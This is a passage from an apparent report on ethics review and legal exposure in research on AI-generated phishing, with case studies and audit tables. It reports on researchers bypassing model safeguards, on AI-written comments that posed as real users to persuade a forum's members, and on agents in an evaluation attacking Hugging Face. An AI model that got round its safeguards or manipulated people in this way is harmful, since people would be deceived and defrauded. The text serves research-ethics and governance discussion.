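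At conferences with an ethics committee, the committee sees a paper only if a reviewer flags it. One or two members then read the paper, question the authors through the submission system and make a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide. Some researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed worried that reviewers absorbed in the technical content would miss ethical problems, and one suggested also checking a random sample of papers.

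A committee with doubts about a paper can accept it and state those doubts publicly. IEEE publishes a short review with every accepted paper, giving the reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns, and the authors may reply. Reviewers could use this review to record that a phishing study debriefed too few people.

USENIX asks the most of authors, who must identify everyone the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team. They must describe tangible harms, such as financial loss, and violations of rights, such as failing to get consent, even if those violations leave nobody worse off. They must also explain what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain.

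Authors must then justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. A study may have been worth running even if some of its output is too dangerous to release. USENIX also tells authors and reviewers that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research, or not to publish it once complete. Its examples of knowledge that could help both defenders and attackers include new insights into why people fall for phishing.

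USENIX does not treat IRB approval as enough, because nobody expects IRBs to know computer security research or its norms well. Authors also can't justify a procedure just by citing an earlier study that used it, since the benefit may have shrunk once the earlier result was known. In phishing research, for example, defenders learn much less from the tenth demonstration that people click on AI-written messages than from the first, even though participants are deceived just as much. USENIX also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then write up how others might avoid it.

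### A worked stakeholder analysis

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a newly released model writes more convincing spear phishing e-mails than last year's model. The team plans to have each model write to 200 staff members in the name of a real colleague, without telling anyone beforehand.

Davis and colleagues separate direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or whose systems or data it uses, from indirect ones, who feel its consequences later. They advise identifying both when the project begins and again when the team works out the detailed design. For this study, a first list might look like this:

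| Stakeholder | Possible harm | What the team could change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 recipients | Deception without consent, embarrassment | Recruit volunteers who accept an incomplete description; log clicks without names; debrief everyone | Some may still feel foolish |
| Colleagues named as senders | Suspicion, confused replies | Ask their permission first | A few awkward conversations |
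| Help desk staff | Extra work | Brief the head of the desk | Roughly seven complaints |
| Students who check the messages | Discomfort at deceiving people they may know | Offer other work, with no penalty for refusing | Pressure to please a supervisor |
| Model providers | Misuse of their service | Report how often each model complied | They may not act |
| Future scam victims | Fraudsters copy the method | Withhold the tool and the record of which messages worked | The result itself tells fraudsters which model to use |

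(The estimate of seven complaints applies the 1.7% rate from the 2005 Indiana experiment to 400 people. A study of volunteers might produce fewer.)

The main benefit goes to security staff, who would learn whether they need stronger defences against the new model. That could justify some deception under the principle of beneficence. The original plan fails the principle of respect for persons, because neither the recipients nor the named colleagues had a chance to refuse. USENIX expects authors to explain their choice when principles conflict like this.

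The team can avoid most of the conflict because comparing two models doesn't require complete secrecy. Volunteers who know that something is being withheld would serve almost as well. The research should therefore go ahead under the revised plan, but not under the original one. If the team had written its analysis only after sending the messages, it would have been too late to fix the problem.

The decision to publish has to wait for the results. Suppose 40 of 200 volunteers click on the old model's messages and 60 of 200 on the new model's. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the new model is probably more convincing, though perhaps only slightly. Fraudsters are likely to try a new model anyway, so they would learn little from the two rates. A list of the 60 successful messages would help them more, and few defenders need it. The team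 should publish the rates and share the list only with vetted researchers.

But if the team found that one kind of message got past a widely used spam filter every time, it might have good reason to delay publishing that part of the paper to give the filter's maker time to respond, even though the decision to run the study had been sound.

### What published papers report about ethics

Before conferences required an ethics section, most papers had none. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four main conferences published in 2024. Of these, 839 (73%) did not discuss ethics, many of them theoretical papers or proposals for better system designs, and 159 (14%) discussed the balance of risks and benefits. Hantke and colleagues got a similar result when they searched the same year's papers for ethics-related terms and found them in 22%.

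Papers involving people discussed ethics much more often. Of 116 such papers, 102 discussed ethics and 99 mentioned approval or some other review by an ethics board. Nine reported that their authors wanted a review but had no board to ask. Only 64 mentioned informed consent, although some of the other researchers may have obtained it without reporting it. A paper on a phishing study with participants is therefore likely to say more about ethics than the average security paper, but it may focus on participants and say little about misuse.

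The same team interviewed 24 security researchers, who described a good deal of ethical thinking that never appears in papers. Several had dropped ideas because they could not find an acceptable way to test them. Many relied on instinct or on what their supervisors had taught them. One reviewer doubted that anyone could tell from a paper whether the research had been ethical, as opposed to whether the authors had discussed ethics. Another interviewee had seen authors give an IRB as little information as possible to get an easy approval.

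Happe and Cito audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents for hacking into computer systems, research with obvious potential for misuse. They found 35 of the papers through a database search and the other 19, all preprints, by tracing citations to two early studies in the field. Happe coded every paper and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the papers separately, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

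The audit had 11 dimensions, based on *The Menlo Report* and the 2026 conference rules:

- whether the paper discussed ethics;
- who was affected and who benefited;
- whether it weighed harms against benefits;
- whether it recognised dual use;
- how better models might change the risks;
- how the team protected its own experiment;
- whether an ethics board was involved;
- whether the team reported new software flaws;
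- whether it told providers about bypassed safeguards;
- on what terms it released its code or prompts;
- whether it advised defenders.

Happe and Cito found far more recognition of danger than action against it:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment itself | 49 (91%) |
| Some discussion of ethics | 37 (68%) |
| Recognition of dual use | 31 (57%) |
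| Both benefits and harms | 24 (44%) |
| An explicit weighing of the two and a decision to go ahead | 4 (7%) |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 (15%) |
| A deliberate bypass of a model's safeguards | 9 (17%) |
| A report of such a bypass to the provider | 0 |

Eight papers reported a concrete measure, which meant reporting a flaw or bypass, restricting access to the tool for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. The number rises to 18 if general advice on securing a system also counts. Of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, only seven reported a concrete measure, and 15 reported no measure of any kind.

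The results on the remaining dimensions were similar. Only two papers acknowledged that better models would make their agent more dangerous. Researchers published the agent's code in 21 cases and printed offensive prompts without the full code in six more. Four papers gave security as the reason for withholding or restricting code. Happe and Cito identified nine papers that might have benefited from an ethics review but did not report one. Another paper reported a screening that found the study did not need IRB review, and Happe and Cito agreed. Only one paper involved a new software flaw, and its researchers reported the flaw to the vendor.

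The gap between 57% and 15% depends partly on what counts as a measure. Another 23 papers did not mention whether their code was available, and some of those teams may have kept it private out of caution. Happe and Cito also made the most generous count they could. They counted general advice and withholding code without saying so as measures, and took protection of the lab as a sign that the team had recognised the danger. On that count, 52 papers recognised the danger and 38 acted on it. The true gap is probably between the two, since teams also keep code private for reasons unrelated to safety.

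The finding about bypasses is harder to discount because it doesn't depend on how strict a definition is used. Nine teams got around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the provider. Three other papers reported contacting a provider about dangerous capabilities, so researchers in the field know this is possible. The audit covers only what papers report, so some of the nine teams may have told the provider without mentioning it.

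All of this is only indirect evidence about scam research. The audit covers only agents that break into computers and leaves out studies that merely measure what a model can do, so it excludes studies of social engineering. Most of the hacking papers also had no human participants, so their authors dealt less with ethics boards than phishing researchers do. But phishing researchers could easily share the habit that Happe and Cito describe, of protecting the experiment more carefully than the public. For example, a team might debrief every participant and then release the tool used to deceive them.

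### Two studies that review did not stop

The "hypocrite commits" study tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent its developers small code changes that looked like improvements but contained hidden weaknesses. They said they stepped in before any of the flawed changes entered the software. The developers who read the changes had not agreed to take part.

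The study's design was close to a covert phishing test. The researchers sent a misleading message to people at work and waited to see whether they would notice. But the researchers did not realise that they were enrolling participants, and did not ask an IRB beforehand. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report that reviewers at IEEE S&P advised them to contact an IRB, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The conference accepted the paper.

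After the study became widely known in April 2021, a leading Linux developer stopped accepting contributions from the university, and the authors withdrew the paper. The IRB had the power to object but concluded that the study was outside its remit, perhaps because the researchers described it as a test of a process. The conference reviewers noticed a problem but relied on the IRB to resolve it. IEEE S&P and USENIX both set up ethics committees for their 2022 conferences. Nine of the researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues named the Linux case as a reason for the growing attention to ethics.

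The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit went wrong for a different reason. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds, to measure how persuasive the comments were. The accounts posed as ordinary users, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a model first inferred the recipient's age, gender and political views from earlier posts. The forum's users did not know about the experiment, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

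A university ethics committee reviewed the plan before the study began. The university later told reporters that the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was sensible but not binding. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments during the experiment without consulting the committee again.

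The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and asked the university to block publication. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university announced that its committee would review such studies more strictly. The moderators had no formal role in the review but influenced the outcome more than the committee that had seen the plan.

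The two cases call for different remedies. The Linux study needed a board that could recognise deception of people even when the researchers described the work as a test of software development. The Zurich committee recognised the problem but needed the power to insist on changes, and a rule requiring the researchers to consult it again before altering the deception. A conference committee could not have prevented either experiment, because it would have seen only the finished paper.

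Consulting the affected community might have helped in both cases. The researchers could have asked a few senior Linux developers, or the forum's moderators, for permission without warning everyone else. If the moderators had refused, the researchers would have had to find another forum or method.

### Companies, journalists and independent researchers

Outside universities, whether anyone reviews a study often depends on the organisation. Some technology companies have their own boards. Microsoft Research runs an IRB, and Google DeepMind has a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee for its studies with participants. Such boards can see unreleased models and internal plans that no university could, and they can act before a test begins. But the company appoints them and may also decide which projects they see.

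One industry researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that companies usually have no ethics department to consult. The researcher's team got an IRB review only because it was working with a university. Another interviewee considered academics too cautious about ethics and industry "dramatically under-cautious". These are two people's views, and companies differ widely, but they fit the fact that American law does not generally require companies to have their privately funded research reviewed.

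Working with a university does not guarantee that an IRB will review a study. In 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts nearly 700,000 users saw, to test whether moods spread between people. Researchers at Cornell University helped design the study and analyse the results. Cornell's IRB decided that it did not have to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The users had agreed only to the company's general terms. An AI company could divide a manipulation test in the same way, collecting the data itself and bringing in academics for the analysis.

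AI companies have tested persuasion with people in gentler ways. In 2024, Anthropic asked participants how strongly they agreed with a claim, showed them an argument written by a person or a model, and asked again. OpenAI took posts from the same Reddit forum that the Zurich researchers later used, had its models write replies, and asked human evaluators to rate them. Because OpenAI did not post the replies, it could compare models without deceiving the forum's users, but the test measured how persuasive evaluators found the replies, not whether anyone changed their mind.

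Tests like these need less scrutiny than a test that deceives participants with a week of false friendship, but companies may well move on to longer and more realistic ones as they try to measure manipulation. When companies publish a result, they should name the body that approved the study and say whether that body had the power to stop it. Outside evaluators who work inside a company could also check this, if their agreement covers tests with people as well as tests of the model.

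Journalists usually answer to their editors instead of an ethics board. The Common Rule excludes journalism that focuses directly on specific individuals, so a reporter who interviews a fraud victim does not need IRB approval. Sending test scams to a group of volunteers to see how many click is much closer to ordinary research. An IRB approved the 2025 study of older volunteers, in which a Reuters journalist helped with recruitment and interviews. When Reuters reporters only asked chatbots to write scams, there were no participants for a board to protect.

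Independent researchers may have no ethics board to review their work. Some commercial boards review studies for a fee, but one of the researchers interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues had no access to a board and could not afford an external one. USENIX asks authors without a board to say so clearly and still expects them to analyse the ethics of their work, but the first outside review may come after the study is over. Researchers in this position have a strong reason to choose a disclosed test, or to find a university partner before deceiving anyone.

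### Objections to heavier review

One interviewee complained of waiting three months for an IRB to reply, and in that time a provider may have replaced the model under test. A board could approve a procedure once, with limits on the messages and who receives them, and let the team repeat it on later models without a new review. The team would need to return only to change the deception, which the Zurich researchers reportedly did without asking.

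Reviewers are also inconsistent. One interviewee told Hantke and colleagues about a paper that one leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Half of the interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year. Reviewers can lack local knowledge too. A researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that a reviewer had objected to a study because the reviewer wrongly assumed that students at that university shared rooms.

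Hantke and colleagues asked their interviewees about a single ethics committee for all four conferences. The interviewees liked the idea, scoring it 4.0 out of 5 on average, but doubted that anyone could staff it, fund it and fit it around four sets of deadlines. A shared body that sets common rules and lets each conference review its own papers seems more practical. As a first step, Hantke's team has opened a public wiki of existing policies. Bringing in outside ethics experts was more popular, at 4.6, and USENIX has already paired philosophers with security researchers on its committee. For scam research, it would also be useful to include someone who works with fraud victims.

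A more serious objection is that rules lead researchers to fill in paperwork instead of thinking about ethics. When USENIX made ethics sections mandatory for its 2025 conference, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. One conference chair said nearly everyone they had spoken to hated the requirement. Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Another interviewee compared the likely effect to that of strict password rules, which lead people to reuse their passwords.

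However, more than half of the interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that writing the ethics section helped them reflect, and one had thought harder about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference. The best reply is to change what authors must include in the section. Happe and Cito expect that authors could satisfy most of the new rules by describing stakeholders and possible harms without doing anything about them. They would rather ask what concrete steps prevent the harm and what remaining harm the authors accept. A language model can easily write that a team "carefully considered misuse", but inventing the date on which the team told a provider about a bypass is riskier because the provider can deny it.

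Some researchers doubt that rejecting a paper achieves much, since the experiment is over and the authors can publish elsewhere. Two of the interviewees replied that papers in lesser venues have little impact and do nothing for an academic's career. Their reply is fair if the aim is to discourage other researchers from cutting corners, but it doesn't help if the content itself is dangerous, because a fraudster can use a preprint just as well as a prize-winning paper.

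Earlier advice would do more to prevent harm, and many of the researchers interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues wanted a body to consult while designing a study. But two senior researchers said that an ethics advice service for authors had once existed and closed because few people used it, and that the authors who most needed advice might not have realised it. A voluntary service would probably have missed the Linux study for the same reason.

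Conferences and universities could require early review for a small group of studies, such as those that deceive people without their consent or plan to release a working attack tool. Researchers running a disclosed survey could answer a short checklist instead. Limiting early review this way would spare reviewers, who are already struggling because submissions to the main conferences have more than doubled since 2020. Someone would still have to decide which studies belong in the group, but before sending any messages, a team can tell whether either description fits its study.

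## Legal risks for the researcher

A research team can have approval from its institutional review board (IRB) and still break the law. The IRB can waive the requirement for participants' consent, but it cannot suspend a fraud statute, and its decision does not bind a prosecutor or a bank named in a test message. In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) write that many academics ignore legal risk or assume that the IRB has dealt with it. They recommend treating law and ethics as separate questions, and USENIX also encourages its authors to consider both.

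Researchers are often unsure what the law allows. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) reports interviews with researchers in the EU. Some assumed that their work was legal, and others left the matter to the companies that supplied their data. One researcher's scan of the internet reached a server that the police were monitoring, and explaining that the scan was legal did not help.

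A university's lawyers may not help much. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) drew on interviews with dozens of researchers in the US and the UK. Their experiences with institutional lawyers were, on balance, more negative than positive, and one participant warned that these lawyers "are there to protect the university". The stakes also vary within a team. Xiao and colleagues point out that a graduate student on a visa could lose it over a fraud conviction, while a tenured professor has more security.

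### Acts that create exposure

| Act | Example | Law that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be someone else | The Indiana researchers wrote to students in the names of real friends | Fraud and identity laws |
| Using a brand | The human experts working with Heiding and colleagues used a well-known university's name | Trademark law, state anti-phishing laws |
| Collecting personal data | Czybik and colleagues searched the web for information on 7,741 staff | Data protection law |
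| Sending unsolicited mail | A test message advertises a paid workshop to strangers | The US CAN-SPAM Act, which covers commercial e-mail |
| Making or keeping fraud tools | A team builds a fake login page | British fraud law, US law on access devices |
| Breaking a provider's terms | A team has a commercial model write a scam | Contract law |

None of these examples shows that anyone broke the law. Legality depends largely on who gave permission and what information the researchers collected. California's 2005 anti-phishing law, for instance, forbids anyone to ask for identifying information online while posing as a business without its approval, even if nobody loses money. A message that only invites a click seems to fall outside the law, but a fake bank page that collects passwords could break it even if the researchers delete every password immediately.

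### American fraud law

Xiao and colleagues were planning to test how well websites check users' ages, and had taken care not to gain unauthorised access to any system. They then realised that fraud law was the bigger obstacle, because the test involved presenting false information and identity documents.

They name four parts of federal law that matter most:

- wire fraud, which covers deception by electronic communication;
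- identity fraud and identity theft;
- access-device fraud, which covers items such as credit card numbers;
- the fraud clause of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking.

Wire fraud is the broadest offense that could apply. A prosecutor must show a material deception, an intent to defraud, the use of interstate communication, and a scheme that would have cost the victim money or property if it had succeeded. A covert phishing study involves deception, and some courts treat any message sent over the internet as interstate. The case would therefore depend on whether the researcher intended to defraud and whether the scheme put the victim's money or property at risk.

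A team that only counts clicks on a harmless page has a good defence, because it takes no money or property. But making no profit is not a sufficient defence. The Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property, so a team that tricked an employee into sending it an internal document would be at greater risk.

Xiao and colleagues see legal risk not only in phishing but also in penetration tests, web scraping, studies in which participants follow a script, fake accounts, audits of online platforms, attacks on AI models and research with identity documents. In several of these, the researchers deceive a computer instead of a person, for example by telling a chatbot a false story to test its safeguards. It is unclear how far fraud law applies to such cases, but prosecutors did charge Aaron Swartz with wire fraud after he disguised his computer's identity while downloading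 academic articles in bulk.

Free speech law gives researchers limited protection. In 2018, a federal court recognised that they have a constitutional interest in harmlessly misrepresenting their identities to websites. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that speech used to commit fraud is unprotected, and misleading a website is easier to defend than misleading its users.

Despite the paper's title, Xiao and colleagues do not draft an exemption from fraud law. They offer three ethical conditions under which deception in security research can be justified:

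- Less deceptive methods would not be feasible or effective.
- The study is valuable enough to warrant the deception.
- Bystanders face minimal or no harm, injustice or violation of their rights.

These conditions would need revision before a legislature could apply them to phishing studies. The third protects bystanders, but the person most likely to be harmed in a phishing study is the recipient. The first two are matters of judgement, so a researcher could not know in advance whether a court would find that the study met them.

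Researchers should get documented permission where they can, use no more deception than the study needs, and avoid obtaining anything of value. They can follow the example of film prop makers, who design fake documents to be convincing only on screen. A phishing study, for instance, could use a login page that accepts only invented accounts.

An employer can allow a test of its own systems, but it cannot consent for a bank that the test message impersonates. Xiao and colleagues also warn that obtaining consent by deception is likely to cause more trouble, which is a problem for any study with a cover story.

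### Whether an exemption would shelter fraud

The main argument against an exemption is that fraudsters would use it too. Jakobsson and two colleagues conceded in 2008 that a study identical to reality "constitutes a real-world fraud attempt". If a study and a scam look the same, a court has to distinguish them by intent, and a fraudster can lie about that. A gang could set up a research company, send fraudulent messages and present a study plan only if police investigated.

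Courts have faced a similar problem with undercover journalists. In a case against the broadcaster ABC, a federal appeals court said that journalists have no privilege to trespass, but it rejected the fraud claim, partly because the reporters' only scheme was to expose bad practices. This let the court protect genuine reporting without exempting everyone who claimed to be a reporter.

A narrow exemption could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring researchers to file their study plan with a review body before sending any messages. It could also exclude any study that takes money or stores working passwords. Those rules would make the exemption of little use to fraudsters, but independent researchers without access to a review board would get no protection from it. A study that takes nothing of value already has a good defence against a wire fraud charge, so the exemption would mainly give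 researchers more certainty.

That certainty would still have some value, because Pisaniello and colleagues found that legal fears had led researchers to abandon projects or keep quiet about security flaws they had discovered. Their participants mentioned contract law most often, followed by the CFAA, copyright law, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and then fraud. Most of them were not phishing researchers, who may have more reason to worry about fraud. Even so, an exemption from fraud law alone would not address contract law, the most common concern.

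### Hacking laws and British fraud law

The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" but does not explain what that means, as EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) complains. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, holding that people who are entitled to use a computer system do not violate the CFAA just by using it for a purpose its owner forbids. Reading public web pages to build a profile is therefore fairly safe, but logging in with a password that a participant has given away is risky unless the system's operator has agreed.

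In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This helps researchers who look for flaws in software, but companies can still sue, and the policy does not cover wire fraud.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the main statute is the Fraud Act 2006. Fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it or risk losing it. A harmless test link does not fit that description. The Act's provisions on tools may be a greater concern, because they make it an offence to possess an article for use in fraud, or to make or supply one knowing that it is designed for fraud. "Article" includes software and data.

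Companies openly sell software for phishing drills, so having such a tool is not automatically a crime. A team that keeps its tool on a university server and uses it only on consenting volunteers can explain what it is for. That explanation is weaker if the team publishes the complete tool, because the team can no longer control who uses it. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes it an offence to supply a tool believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking, which could apply to software that steals passwords.

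Parliament wrote no research defence into either Act. In July 2026, Pisaniello and colleagues still described the Computer Misuse Act as so broad that it appears to cover much good-faith research.

### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even when it is public, so a profile compiled from web pages is covered. Researchers need a lawful basis for processing this data, such as consent, a public task or a legitimate interest. Research is not a lawful basis in itself. The regulation relaxes some rules for research if researchers use safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary and replacing names with codes.

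One of these allowances matters especially for covert tests. A team that gets someone's data from other sources must normally tell that person within a month, but it may hold back if telling them would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. It must still protect the person's rights. No equivalent exception covers data that people provide themselves, so a volunteer who fills in a sign-up form is entitled to know at that point what the data is for.

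A cover story may therefore be harder to justify under the GDPR than a covert search. Telling volunteers that their details will be used for marketing e-mails, when the real purpose is to write scams, is difficult to reconcile with the duty to inform them. Authorised deception is easier to defend if the form accurately describes how the team will use the data and withholds only details such as which messages are fake.

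The research provisions also do not excuse collecting data that a study never uses. The Braunschweig team, for example, needed to know which recipients of generic messages had a public profile, but it could have recorded only that and deleted the rest.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In July 2026, the package still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Until it becomes law, researchers have to follow the existing rules. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament can change separately.

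### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI. Heiding and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI phishing "directly violates" the Act's guidelines and conflicts with at least three of its eight bans, those on subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and emotion recognition. Their claim is partly right about real scams, but overstated.

The ban on manipulation fits best. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it as covering "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. A phishing e-mail is deceptive, though not subliminal, since people read it consciously. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the system must also materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. An AI-written scam that empties a pensioner's account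 could meet all these conditions.

The other two bans fit poorly. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers people at risk because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, whereas Heiding and colleagues described mental shortcuts that everyone uses. Emotion recognition means inferring people's feelings, which is different from pressuring them by e-mail, and the Act bans it only in workplaces and schools.

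Their own experiment probably would not have broken the ban on manipulation either, because opening a harmless link causes no significant harm. In any case, the ban did not yet apply, since it took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists only two new bans. These cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and took effect on 2 December 2026.

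FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, so good intentions are not a defence. Researchers are in a stronger legal position if they can show that significant harm was unlikely, which is harder after a week of pretending to be a participant's friend than after a single e-mail.

The Act also has two exclusions for research (quoted by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy). One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university's own phishing tool might qualify, but the commercial model inside it would not. Recital 25, an explanatory passage in the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), confirms that other AI systems used in research should remain subject to the Act.

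The other exclusion covers research and testing before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company can rely on it when an unreleased model writes scams to simulated victims. If the company sends those scams to real people, it probably loses the exclusion. Neither exclusion removes duties under the GDPR.

### Providers' terms and account suspension

A team that asks a commercial model to write a scam may be breaking the provider's usage policy, as Anthropic made clear in its reply to Reuters about phishing. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States*, misusing one's own account is unlikely to be a federal crime in itself. However, Xiao and colleagues caution that it is still unclear how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to attacks on AI models. Sharing a login could add to the risk because a breach of the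 terms can be a step towards a CFAA claim, as *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) explains.

A provider could also sue for breach of contract, but in recent cases over data collected from websites, courts have found little or no damage to compensate. Suspension is the more practical threat because the provider can do it without going to court. Meta suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its handling of political advertising. A team that loses access halfway through a phishing study may be unable to finish it, and colleagues on the same account could lose access too.

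USENIX expects authors who break a provider's terms to have weighed the risks and concluded that doing so was appropriate, but it lets them leave their reasons out of the paper. This protects the authors, but other researchers learn little about how providers react.

### Which safe harbours cover social engineering

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Several exist or have been proposed, but they mostly cover tests of computers and models.

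| Protection | What it covers | Does it cover sending test scams to people? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal prosecution under the CFAA for good-faith security research | Not clearly, and it does not cover wire fraud |
| US copyright exemption for security research | Bypassing technical locks on software | No |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues, 2024 | Lawsuits and account suspensions by AI companies that adopt it | No, though it could protect having a model write the scams |
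| CISA's template for federal agencies' disclosure policies | Good-faith testing of an agency's systems | No, it expressly rules out phishing |

Longpre and colleagues' proposal would help most with the part of a study in which a model writes the messages. Pisaniello and colleagues similarly suggest that companies consider pledging not to threaten good-faith researchers. For scam research, companies should specify whether the pledge covers requests for working phishing messages and whether it protects researchers' accounts as well as the researchers themselves.

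A provider can waive its own claims, but it cannot consent on behalf of a message's recipients or the bank whose name the message uses. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state sued in November over an evaluation whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The lawsuit suggests that testers may have to answer in court for harm to third parties.

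Until a safe harbour covers social engineering, a research team must get each permission separately. For a workplace test, it needs written approval from the employer and from any organisation it impersonates. If the model provider's terms forbid the work, it also needs an agreement with the provider. Volunteers can consent through authorised deception. If a bank refuses to let researchers use its name, they can invent a bank, although people may trust an unfamiliar one less.
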